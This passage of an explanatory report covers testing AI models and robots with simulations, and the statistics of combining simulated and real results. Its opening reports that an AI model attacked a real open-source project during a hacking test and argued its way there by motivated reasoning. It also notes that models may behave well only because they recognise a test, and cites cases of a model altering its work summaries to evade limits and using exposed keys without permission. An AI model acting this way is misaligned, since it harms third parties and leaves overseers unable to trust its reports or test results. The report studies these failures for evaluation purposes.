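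Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. All 15 types of invalid argument that the researchers identified in the models' answers supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

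Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% is much higher than the 21% in the original exercise because it is the chance of an attack once the model has already reached that point, which many runs might never do. The comparison with other models has a related weakness, because they had to continue a plan that Mythos 5 had begun and that they might not have chosen.

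### Why a lower attack rate is hard to interpret

To find out whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and an unrelated third party that the model could attack. They tested five models from Anthropic (Mythos and Opus) and three from OpenAI (GPT). The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party and, when it didn't, the main explanation stated in its reasoning.

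| Model | Runs | Attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
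| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may behave well because they recognize the test, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement.

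For the second explanation to account for the whole drop in the attack rate to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognize 99.5% of the runs as tests. This assumes that it never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. If its real recognition rate is lower, some of the improvement must have another cause. But researchers can count only the recognition that a model writes down, so they can't rule out a rate of 99.5%.

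A third possible explanation for GPT-5.5's perfect score is that it might have attacked if the attack had been easier, since its reasoning usually cited practical obstacles. The same concern applies to Opus 4.8, which also ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. Both models' low attack rates may partly reflect limited ability, and a more capable successor with the same values could attack more often.

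GPT-6 Astra's result could be misleading in the opposite direction, because the model might be more cautious if it thought the target was real. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Any replay of the July incident has this problem, because Mythos 5 falsely believed its target was simulated, and in a reconstruction that belief is true. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. They still recommend treating attacks in simulation as important evidence, since the original incident shows that a model can also conclude that real people are simulated.

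### From an incident to the next test

The 100 scenarios turned one incident into a test for later models. AISI ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attack activity from it than from the two earlier OpenAI models. AISI therefore found a problem in a new model without exposing anyone to it. Waymo could use the Santa Monica crash in the same way, by varying the girl's speed, the taxi's approach and the gap between the cars, and testing every new version of its software on the resulting scenarios.

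AISI also changed its live tests, pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reviewed how it designs tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is clearly right, but isolation also makes tests less realistic. If every connection leads to an imitation, a capable model has more chances to detect the imitation, and its behaviour becomes harder to interpret.

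The larger weakness is that tests built from incidents cover only what has already happened. The AISI scenarios vary the target and the setting, but all are hacking challenges in which a model might attack a third party. The six cases OpenAI disclosed included a model that altered its own work summaries to disregard its normal limits, and another that found exposed access keys and used them without permission to look up earnings figures. A test based on the AISI incident would probably have missed both. Likewise, simulating thousands of variations on a child running out from between cars would not reveal that a taxi drives past stopped school buses.

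Repeated use can weaken these tests too. Developers who know a scenario can adjust a system until it passes, and the pass is weaker evidence of how the system would handle similar situations outside the test. Keeping back some variations of the scenario for a final check would help, provided the developers don't use those results for further adjustments.

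## Combining paired simulated and real results

Developers usually have a few real runs and many simulated ones, and they would like to use both to estimate a failure rate or any other average. Researchers have mostly used paired runs to judge simulators, but the same pairs can also be used to correct a simulator's results.

### Why pooling gives the wrong answer

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 62 of 100 real attempts and 7,500 of 10,000 simulated ones. Pooling them gives 7,562 successes in 10,100 attempts, or 74.9%, with a 95% interval from 74.0% to 75.7%. But 99% of those attempts took place in the simulator, so the interval describes performance in the simulator. The real attempts alone give a 95% interval from 52% to 71%, which lies entirely below the pooled one.

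Adding simulated runs makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. Giving the simulated runs less weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If each source had half the weight, the estimate would be 68.5%, still well above the real result only because the simulator is too easy.

### Correcting the simulator with pairs

Let F be the real score on a case and G the simulated score on the same case. Over the whole operational domain,

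average of F = average of G + average of (F − G)

Developers can measure the average of G very precisely, because simulated runs are cheap. The average of F − G requires paired runs, but if the simulator is good, the differences vary little and a modest number of pairs is enough. With n paired cases and k cases run only in simulation,

estimate = (average of G over the k simulated-only cases) + (average of F − G over the n pairs)

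Suppose the developers also simulate the 100 cases that the arm attempted in reality, with these results.

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 60 | 18 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 20 |

On these 100 cases, the arm succeeded 78 times in simulation and 62 times in reality, so the simulator overstates success by 16 percentage points. Subtracting 16 points from the simulator's general success rate of 75% gives an estimate of 59% for the real success rate. This is lower than the 62% from the real attempts because the 100 cases happened to be slightly easier than average, with a simulated success rate of 78% rather than 75%.

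The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes it less precise. The usual measure of precision is the variance of the estimate, which reflects how much the estimate would change if the developers repeated the whole experiment. The confidence interval's margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance. In this example, the correction reduces the variance by 25%, so the margin of error falls from 9.5 to 8.2 percentage points. The developers would have needed about 134 real attempts to get the same precision without the simulator.

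### Two forms of one idea

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced for combining a machine-learning model's predictions with a small number of reliable measurements. For example, astronomers can classify a few galaxies by eye, let a model classify the rest, and use the overlap to correct the model. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots with a method called SureSim, in which the simulator takes the place of the model. They simulate all n + k cases, choose n of them at random for real trials, and calculate

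estimate = (average of G over all n + k cases) + (average of F − G over the n pairs)

The only change from the earlier formula is that the paired cases also count towards the simulator's average. Badithela and colleagues call the second term the rectifier.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start from control variates, an older technique for making an expensive measurement more precise with a cheap one that is correlated with it. Their formula includes a weight, β:

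estimate = (average of F over the n pairs) − β × (average of G over the n pairs − average of G over the k other cases)

The bracket measures how much easier or harder than usual the paired cases were in simulation, and β determines how much of that difference to remove from the real result. Setting β to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the real result unchanged. In the robot-arm example, the best β is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 60% and reduces the variance by 33%, compared with 25% for the basic correction.

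Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that both forms are algebraically the same as methods that survey statisticians have developed since the 1970s. For example, a survey team might have tax records for a whole population but be able to interview only a sample. If the sample happens to be richer or poorer than average, the team can use the records to correct for that, much as researchers can use the simulator to correct for a set of cases that happens to be easy.

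### How the gain depends on correlation

For a given β, the variance of the Sim2Val estimate is

(1/n) × [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (1/k) × β² Var(G)

Here Var(F) and Var(G) are the variances of single real and simulated scores, and Cov(F, G) is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The expression is smallest when

β = (k/(k + n)) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

Putting this β back into the expression gives

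variance = (1/n) × (1 − (k/(k + n)) × ρ²) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Real runs alone would have a variance of Var(F)/n, so the simulator reduces it by the fraction (k/(k + n)) × ρ². With 138 pairs and 781 other simulated cases, k/(k + n) is 0.85. A correlation of 0.9 then reduces the variance by 0.85 × 0.81, or about 69%.

| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Reduction in interval width | Real runs needed for the same precision without simulation |
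|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 139 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 11% | 175 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 24% | 236 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 44% | 443 |
| 1 | 85% | 61% | 919 |

Because the correlation is squared, a moderately good simulator helps much less than one might expect. The formula can also be written as

variance = Var(F) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + k)]

The simulator can predict a share ρ² of the variation in real scores. That share averages out over all n + k cases, while the rest averages out over only the n real runs. Unlimited simulation would therefore raise the reduction from 69% to 81% at a correlation of 0.9, and from 21% to 25% at a correlation of 0.5. To raise it further, the developers would need more real runs or a better simulator.

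Luo and colleagues also derive how best to divide a fixed budget between real and simulated runs. Suppose a real run costs $100, a simulated run costs $1 and the developers have $10,000. At a correlation of 0.9, they should do about 83 real runs and 1,700 simulated ones, which gives 72% less variance than 100 real runs alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the best division gives only 16% less. At 0.07, they should spend all the money on real runs.

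### Driving and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker Nvidia, tested Sim2Val on recordings of a self-driving car. Their simulator rebuilt each scene from the car's log, replayed two seconds of it, and then let the driving software control the simulated car for eight seconds. They compared the simulated and real cars on their distance to the nearest vehicle and how far they strayed from the centre of the lane. All correlations between the simulated and real measurements exceeded 0.9.

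| Measure | Pairs | Other simulated cases | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle, intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Nearest vehicle, curved roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Lane position, intersections | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Lane position, curved roads | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

The top result is close to the 85% that a perfect simulator would achieve with this number of cases. It reduced the margin of error on the average distance from about 19% of that distance to 9%. Reaching 9% without simulation would have taken 807 real runs.

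However, these conditions favoured agreement, because each simulation started from a real scene and lasted a few seconds, and the distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on how much traffic there was at the start. The two distances would probably agree fairly well even if the simulator got some of the car's reactions wrong.

In another of their experiments, both sets of results came from simulation. They used open-loop tests, which require fewer resources, to improve estimates from closed-loop tests. The open-loop results were less useful for predicting near-collisions than for predicting errors in the car's path. Near long vehicles, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results was 0.79 for the average path error, which reduced the number of closed-loop runs needed from 715 to 350. At intersections, the correlation was only about 0.43 for whether the car came within one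 second of a collision, so even unlimited open-loop tests would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 18%.

The method hardly helped with a four-legged walking robot. The researchers gave the robot 200 commands to move at a certain speed and direction, and measured how closely it followed each one over two seconds. They simulated the same 200 commands and another 400. The correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%.

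They then trained a small neural network to predict the real score from the simulated score and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the 50 pairs used for training, out of 200, could not also be used in the estimate. The variance of the estimate was about 6% lower than that of the average of all 200 real trials.

The paper gives a larger figure, stating that matching this result without simulation would have required 38% more real tests. By the variance formula, 145 pairs with the improved correlation are as precise as 200 real trials (200/145 = 1.38). But the 145 leaves out the 50 pairs that trained the mapping. Including them brings the total to 195 real trials, a saving of only five. The larger figure would be fair if the training pairs required no new real trials, for example because the developers already had them from an earlier project.

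The simulator's contribution to the improvement is also unclear. Some commands are harder to follow than others, and the network could have learned this from the commands alone. It may have worked nearly as well without the simulated score, since that score had almost no relationship with the real one.

### A robot arm and unfamiliar objects

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A run earned partial credit if the arm grasped the object but failed to place it. To reduce the effect of chance, they simulated each starting position 20 times with small shifts and averaged the scores.

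They tested two policies. One had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate, so nearly every object was new to it. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 pairs and between 700 and 2,100 extra simulated cases.

| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
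|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

A saving of 25% means that 60 real trials with simulation gave an interval as narrow as 80 did without it. For the tomato policy, the variance of the differences was about half that of the real scores, which might suggest a larger saving. SureSim probably loses some of this gain because its intervals have guaranteed coverage for small samples, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

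In the last row, the simulator made the estimate less precise. SureSim fixes the weight at 1, so it helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Here the differences varied twice as much as the real scores.

The poor result was only partly due to the simulator. The arm almost always succeeded from the three easier positions, which left very little variation to predict. The fourth position was difficult in both simulation and reality, and including it raised the correlation to 0.59. A simulator can therefore seem informative because it separates easy cases from hard ones, yet be useless for predicting the few failures of a system that usually works. This is discouraging for safety testing, where the system under test should usually work.

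Better scoring may save more real trials than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, compares SureSim with a method that scores partial progress and stops testing once the result is clear. That method cut real trials by about 45%. In one comparison between policies, it needed 18 trials where pass-or-fail scoring needed 80.

### The cost of estimating the weight

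Sim2Val avoids the problem in the last row of the table by choosing β from the data. If the simulator is uninformative, β should be close to zero and the estimate should be no worse than one from real runs alone. The variance formula seems to imply this, because ρ² can't be negative.

The formula assumes that the developers know the best β, but they have to estimate it from the same few pairs. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate how strong the correlation must be for the simulator to help despite the estimation error. If scores follow a bell curve and simulation is unlimited, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.071 for 200. The walking robot's correlation was 0.073 with 200 pairs, barely above the threshold, so using the simulator would make almost no difference.

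Using the same pairs to choose β and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make the interval too narrow, because the chosen β is the one that makes the variance look smallest on those pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested Sim2Val's method on artificial data with a known true average. With 100 pairs, its intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have, and the problem worsened as the amount of simulated data grew. In the settings where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's, they missed the true value too often.

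Luo and colleagues acknowledge a small bias and suggest choosing β from separate data, such as tests of earlier versions. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the pairs in half, choosing β on each half and applying it to the other. This raises the threshold for 200 pairs to about 0.10. Splitting is probably still worthwhile for a safety claim, because developers can't tell from their own data whether an interval is too narrow.

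### Doing without pairs

Exact pairs can be hard to obtain. To copy a real scene into a simulator, developers need to know where everything was, and many of their existing data come from older software or other places. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replace the simulated twin with a learned predictor:

1. They convert each case into a list of numbers, for example by running its camera image through an existing vision model and adding the car's speed.
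2. They train a neural network to predict the real score from these numbers. The training data can include simulations, other regions and older versions of the system.
3. They average the network's predictions over many cases from the intended operational domain, for which they don't need real scores.
4. They add the average difference between real and predicted scores in new real tests.

The last two steps are the same correction as before, with the prediction in place of G. The researchers divide the real tests into groups and predict each group's results with a network trained on the other groups, so every test can help with both training and correction. This would have reduced the loss that Sim2Val had with the walking robot.

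In one experiment, researchers trained a driving policy on recordings from the United States and estimated its performance in Germany. The network, trained on American test results, made predictions for 86,848 German recordings. Adding these predictions to the German test results reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%.

In another experiment, they estimated the performance of a new version of a driving policy from 200 tests of that version, 257 untested cases and 1,000 tests of each of five older versions. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, equivalent to running about 325 tests instead of 200. A version of Sim2Val with a learned mapping reduced it by about 34%. When the researchers fixed that version's weight at 1, the variance nearly tripled, because 257 cases were too few to average out the variation in the network's predictions.

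Neither experiment measured driving on the road. The German test compared planned paths with recorded ones in an open loop, and the other used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving. The researchers did test a real robot arm, which had to stack one block on another. They combined 100 real attempts with 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy, and with 200 photographs of starting positions that the arm never attempted. The method consistently reduced the variance, presumably because blocks that are far apart are difficult for either policy.

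Chen and Weng point out that X4Val's intervals are guaranteed only for large samples. They propose a method that needs no pairs and gives valid intervals even for small samples and with any simulator. For each possible value of the real average, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each real run, it uses predictions from a set of simulators to bet on whether the outcome will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, no strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The program therefore rules out any value against which it reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

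Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which leave the interval wide but still valid. In tests on artificial data and three robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the comparison methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real runs. That comparison excludes SureSim, which was usable in only one task. Many of the "simulators" were just assumed averages and spreads, not models of the robot, so much of the gain didn't come from realistic simulation.

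### When the correction goes wrong

The corrections in SureSim, Sim2Val and X4Val are unbiased only if the real tests are a fair sample of the cases the estimate is meant to cover. Suppose a simulator overstates a taxi's score by 5 points on dry roads and by 30 points in rain, and it rains on 20% of trips. The correct adjustment is 10 points. If the developers do all their paired runs on dry roads, they will subtract only 5, and more dry runs will make them more confident in the wrong answer.

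Choosing test cases at random prevents selection bias, but test teams rarely do so. Luo and colleagues note that real data collection often favours interesting or dangerous situations. A team that knows how much more often it chose those situations can reweight the results, as in importance sampling, but reweighting cannot correct for conditions the team never tested.

The extra simulated cases must also come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues photographed their own objects for the pairs but took the extra ones from an existing collection of 3D models, after removing types that had no real counterpart. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. SureSim adjusts the average real score by this difference, which lowers the estimate from 0.83 to about 0.78. This adjustment is right if the 120 paired objects were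 an unusually easy sample of kitchen items. If the extra models were harder for another reason, such as their shape or quality, the adjustment introduces an error. The researchers acknowledge that no sufficiently large collection of matched real and simulated objects exists.

Developers who want to reuse a correction in a new city could reweight the old pairs to match that city's share of rain and night driving. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) shows that this works only if the relationship between the proxy and the reliable measurements (here, the simulated and real results) stays the same. The reweighted correction is still biased if drivers in the new city behave differently in the rain in a way the simulator doesn't model.

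Each version of a system also needs its own correction, calculated from its own pairs of simulated and real results. Suppose an old and a new version of a policy both succeed 70% of the time in reality, but in simulation the old one succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 85%. If the developers calculate a single correction from equal numbers of pairs for both versions, they subtract 12.5 points from each. They then estimate success rates of 67.5% for the old version and 72.5% for the new one, although the real rates are equal. Mozer proves the same result for medical and social experiments that use one correction for two groups, and notes that collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias.

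A change to the simulator is easier to deal with because the real half of each pair is still valid. The developers can rerun the simulated half and recalculate the correction. But they should not tune the simulator on those same pairs, because it would then match them better than it matches other cases, and the correction would be too small.

### Averages and rare failures

A failure rate is also an average, with failures counted as 1 and successes as 0, so the same formulas apply. But they work badly when failures are rare. Suppose a taxi has no failures in 300 paired runs, either on the road or in simulation, and 100 failures in another 100,000 simulated runs. Every paired difference is zero, so the correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. The standard calculation then gives a failure rate of 0.10%, with a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points. However, the simulator may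 miss failures that are too rare to appear in 300 pairs. By the rule of three, 300 real runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

This mistake would not occur with SureSim's guaranteed intervals, but they would be much wider. The correlation is also almost impossible to estimate when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, there is an 87% chance that 138 pairs will contain no real failures.

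A simulator's results can correlate highly with real ones on an everyday measure and still be wrong about rare, dangerous events. For example, a simulator might predict the distance to the nearest vehicle very well in normal traffic and be badly wrong when a child runs into the road. If a child does so once in 1,000 trips, the error will hardly affect a correlation calculated from a few hundred. Two versions of the software can also keep the same average distance from other vehicles while one of them occasionally gets far too close.

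Luo and colleagues say that their method is only one part of validation and suggest extending it to measures of extreme risk, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. With 138 real runs, that average would depend on about seven runs. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies this measure for prediction models when the true outcomes are known only for selected cases. Certifying it requires assuming a limit on how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the observed ones. For a taxi, the developers would have to decide in advance how much more dangerous its untested trips could be than its tested ones.

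## Combining evidence that does not come in pairs

Developers often can't match real and simulated results case by case. A self-driving taxi company may have simulated runs from last year, test-track results for an older version of its software, and trips on real roads in two cities, all covering different situations. Such data don't directly show how much the simulator's results differ from real ones, so the developers have to assume how closely the results from each source resemble those of the taxi they are about to release. The main statistical methods differ in how they represent that assumption.

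### Counting simulated runs at a discount

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is before the new test, and updates it with the new results. Medical statisticians use a version called the power prior to bring old trials into new ones. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, give its general form. For simulated data it is

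prior for p ∝ L(p)ʷ × starting prior

Here p is the failure rate, L(p) is the probability of the simulated results if p is correct, ∝ means "is proportional to", and w is a weight from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail results, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that the weight simply scales the counts, so each simulated run counts as w of a real run. Suppose there are s failures in m simulated runs and r failures in n real ones. If the starting prior is uniform, meaning that all failure rates are equally plausible, then

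estimated failure rate = (1 + ws + r) / (2 + wm + n)

The table applies this to a simulator with 20 failures in 10,000 runs and a real test with 2 failures in 200.

| Weight | Simulated runs count as | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 real runs | 0.23% | 0.14% to 0.33% |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.14% to 0.85% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1.06% | 0.2% to 2.5% |
| 0 | none | 1.49% | 0.3% to 3.5% |

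The last estimate is above the observed 1% because the uniform prior acts like one extra failure and one extra success, which matters quite a lot with 200 runs but little with thousands.

The result depends on the weight given to each simulated run. If the company will release the taxi only when the estimate is below 0.5%, it can release it at any weight above about one-fifteenth. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating the analysis with several fixed weights. Reporting the weight at which the decision changes is even more useful, because engineers can then debate whether a simulated run should count for a fifteenth of a real one.

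The power prior assumes that both sources have the same failure rate, with the simulated results simply given less weight. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) points out that the power prior has no term for how similar the sources are. A low weight widens the interval, but the estimate still shifts towards the simulated failure rate of 0.2%.

### What could justify a weight

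One option is to treat the weight as unknown and estimate it from the data, but this has limitations. Shen and colleagues prove that if the two sources differ at all, the estimated weight shrinks to zero as both data sets grow. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that the weight never converges to 1 even when the sources agree perfectly. If all weights are equally plausible at the start, the average weight is 0.5, and perfect agreement raises it to only about 0.6.

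In the worked example, the same method moves the average weight from 0.5 to about 0.44 and gives a failure rate of about 0.34%. That estimate mostly reflects the arbitrary choice to treat all weights as equally plausible. Pawel and colleagues explain that the relevant unit of information is the data set, not the run, and that it is practically impossible to learn from only two sources how much sources vary.

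A better basis is a record of earlier systems that the developers tested in both settings. When errors follow a bell curve, a fixed weight is equivalent to assuming a fixed amount of variation between sources. The weight is then

w = v / (v + d)

where v is the variance of the simulated estimate due to the limited number of runs, and d is the variance of the difference between real and simulated results on earlier systems. For failure rates it makes sense to use logarithms, since errors tend to be multiples. With 20 simulated failures, v is about 1/20. If real rates have typically differed from simulated ones by a factor of two in either direction, d is about 0.48, the weight is about 0.09 and the estimated failure rate is 0.43%. If they have differed by a factor of five, the weight is about 0.02 and the estimate is 0.86%.

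This formula also shows that the weight given to each simulated run should fall as runs accumulate, because more runs reduce v but leave d unchanged. At a typical error of a factor of two, 10,000 simulated runs count as about 940 real ones, but 100,000 count as only about 1,030.

Without such a record, developers must rely on judgement. Shen and colleagues ask the user for the largest tolerable difference between the sources, then choose a prior for the weight that borrows heavily when the sources agree and little when they differ by that much. Engineers can discuss a tolerable difference more easily than an abstract weight. Another possible input is how well the simulated cases match the intended operational domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this by comparing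 the share of cases in each category, such as rainy urban nights, with an estimate of its share on the road. They express the result as a range because data on real conditions are limited. But a good match can't justify a high weight by itself, because the simulated cases can include the right share of rainy nights even if the simulator models rain badly.

Even a well-chosen weight may not reduce the amount of real testing that a strict regulator requires. According to *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, borrowing outside data typically can't raise the chance of approving a good treatment if the chance of approving a bad one must stay strictly below a set limit. The same logic applies to a taxi whose simulated results are already fixed when the real test begins. Borrowing those results only changes how many real failures the company will tolerate, and meeting the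 strict limit means changing that number back. Borrowing saves real runs only if the regulator accepts some risk that the simulator is wrong.

### Giving each source its own rate

A hierarchical model drops the assumption of a single failure rate. Each source i has its own rate pᵢ, and the rates come from a common distribution:

log-odds of pᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where μ is the average across sources and τ² measures how much they vary. The estimate for each source is a compromise between its own results and the average. When failures are rare, the log of the rate is close to the log-odds, and

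log estimate for source i ≈ B × (log of its own rate) + (1 − B) × (log of the average rate), with B = τ² / (τ² + vᵢ)

Suppose the taxi fails twice in 200 trips in a new city, and its average failure rate over many trips in other cities is 0.4%. If cities typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.5, the estimate for the new city is about 0.5%. If they differ by a factor of three, the other cities are less informative and the estimate is about 0.76%.

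The key assumption is that, before seeing the results, the developers have no reason to expect a higher rate from one source than from another. This may be reasonable for similar cities, but it is a poor assumption for a simulator and a road when the developers already know that the simulator leaves out glare. *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) suggests combining a hierarchical model with a power prior for a similar problem, in which several new studies repeat one original. Here, the cities would share a hierarchical model, and a power prior would link their average to the simulator. The model still needs a fair number of cities, because two or three provide very little information about τ².

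### Modelling the simulator's error

Physical measurements, such as stopping distances, contain more information than passes and failures. For these, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced a method that estimates the simulator's error as a separate term:

real result at x = simulated result at x with the best settings + δ(x) + measurement noise

Here x stands for the test conditions, such as the car's speed, and δ(x) is the discrepancy that remains after engineers find the best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, usually chosen so that nearby conditions have similar errors. An error measured at 30 mph then helps estimate the error at 32 mph, but helps much less at 70 mph, so the real and simulated tests don't need to use identical speeds.

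It is hard to tell a wrong setting from a discrepancy. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will stop in 6.4 metres from 10 metres per second, but the real car takes 7.4. The tyres may have less grip than the simulator assumes, or the brakes may start a tenth of a second late. Either explanation fits the measurement. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance would be about 29.5 metres if the cause were grip and about 27.5 if it were late braking. A test at that speed would distinguish the two explanations if they were the only possibilities, but a flexible enough δ could fit both measurements with almost any value for grip.

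*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) reports Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's earlier finding that estimates of physical settings stay biased unless the form of the discrepancy between the simulation and reality is known beforehand. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists some remedies, including measuring several outputs or testing under several conditions. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) discusses a mathematical constraint that makes the physical settings and the discrepancy easier to separate.

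Developers may not need to separate them if they only want predictions. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, find the method unstable for estimating settings but more robust for predicting the physical result. That is reassuring for speeds between those already tested, but outside that range the prediction depends on which explanation is right, as the two-metre difference shows.

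The method is also harder to apply to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) notes that the discrepancy can't be a fixed curve for such systems. If the only real-world evidence is two failures in 200 trips, there is also very little data for estimating a curve.

### Starting from the worst defensible prior

When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that completing a prior with convenient assumptions risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this risk. The assessor states only the beliefs they are prepared to defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least support to the claim.

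Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, and the assessor has confidence θ that it is at most ε, a smaller number. The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After n cases without a failure,

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the assessor is already 80% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000, then 200 clean cases give 83% confidence that it is at most one in 1,000. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,730 clean cases, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three, which does not use earlier evidence.

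Simulated runs don't appear in this formula, but they can help justify the 80%, along with evidence such as design reviews. Someone still has to explain why 80% is reasonable. This makes the role of judgement more visible than a power prior does, but the judgement is no easier to make.

### Evidence from before a change

Developers face a similar problem when they update the software or move it to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize the usual practice of counting all the old evidence or discarding it. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to a car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer.

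Their example assumes 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The 90% figure reflects a fall in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%. With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. They conclude that the winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

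These confidence figures seem too high for a worst case. The prior below meets all three of their conditions.

| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| zero | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

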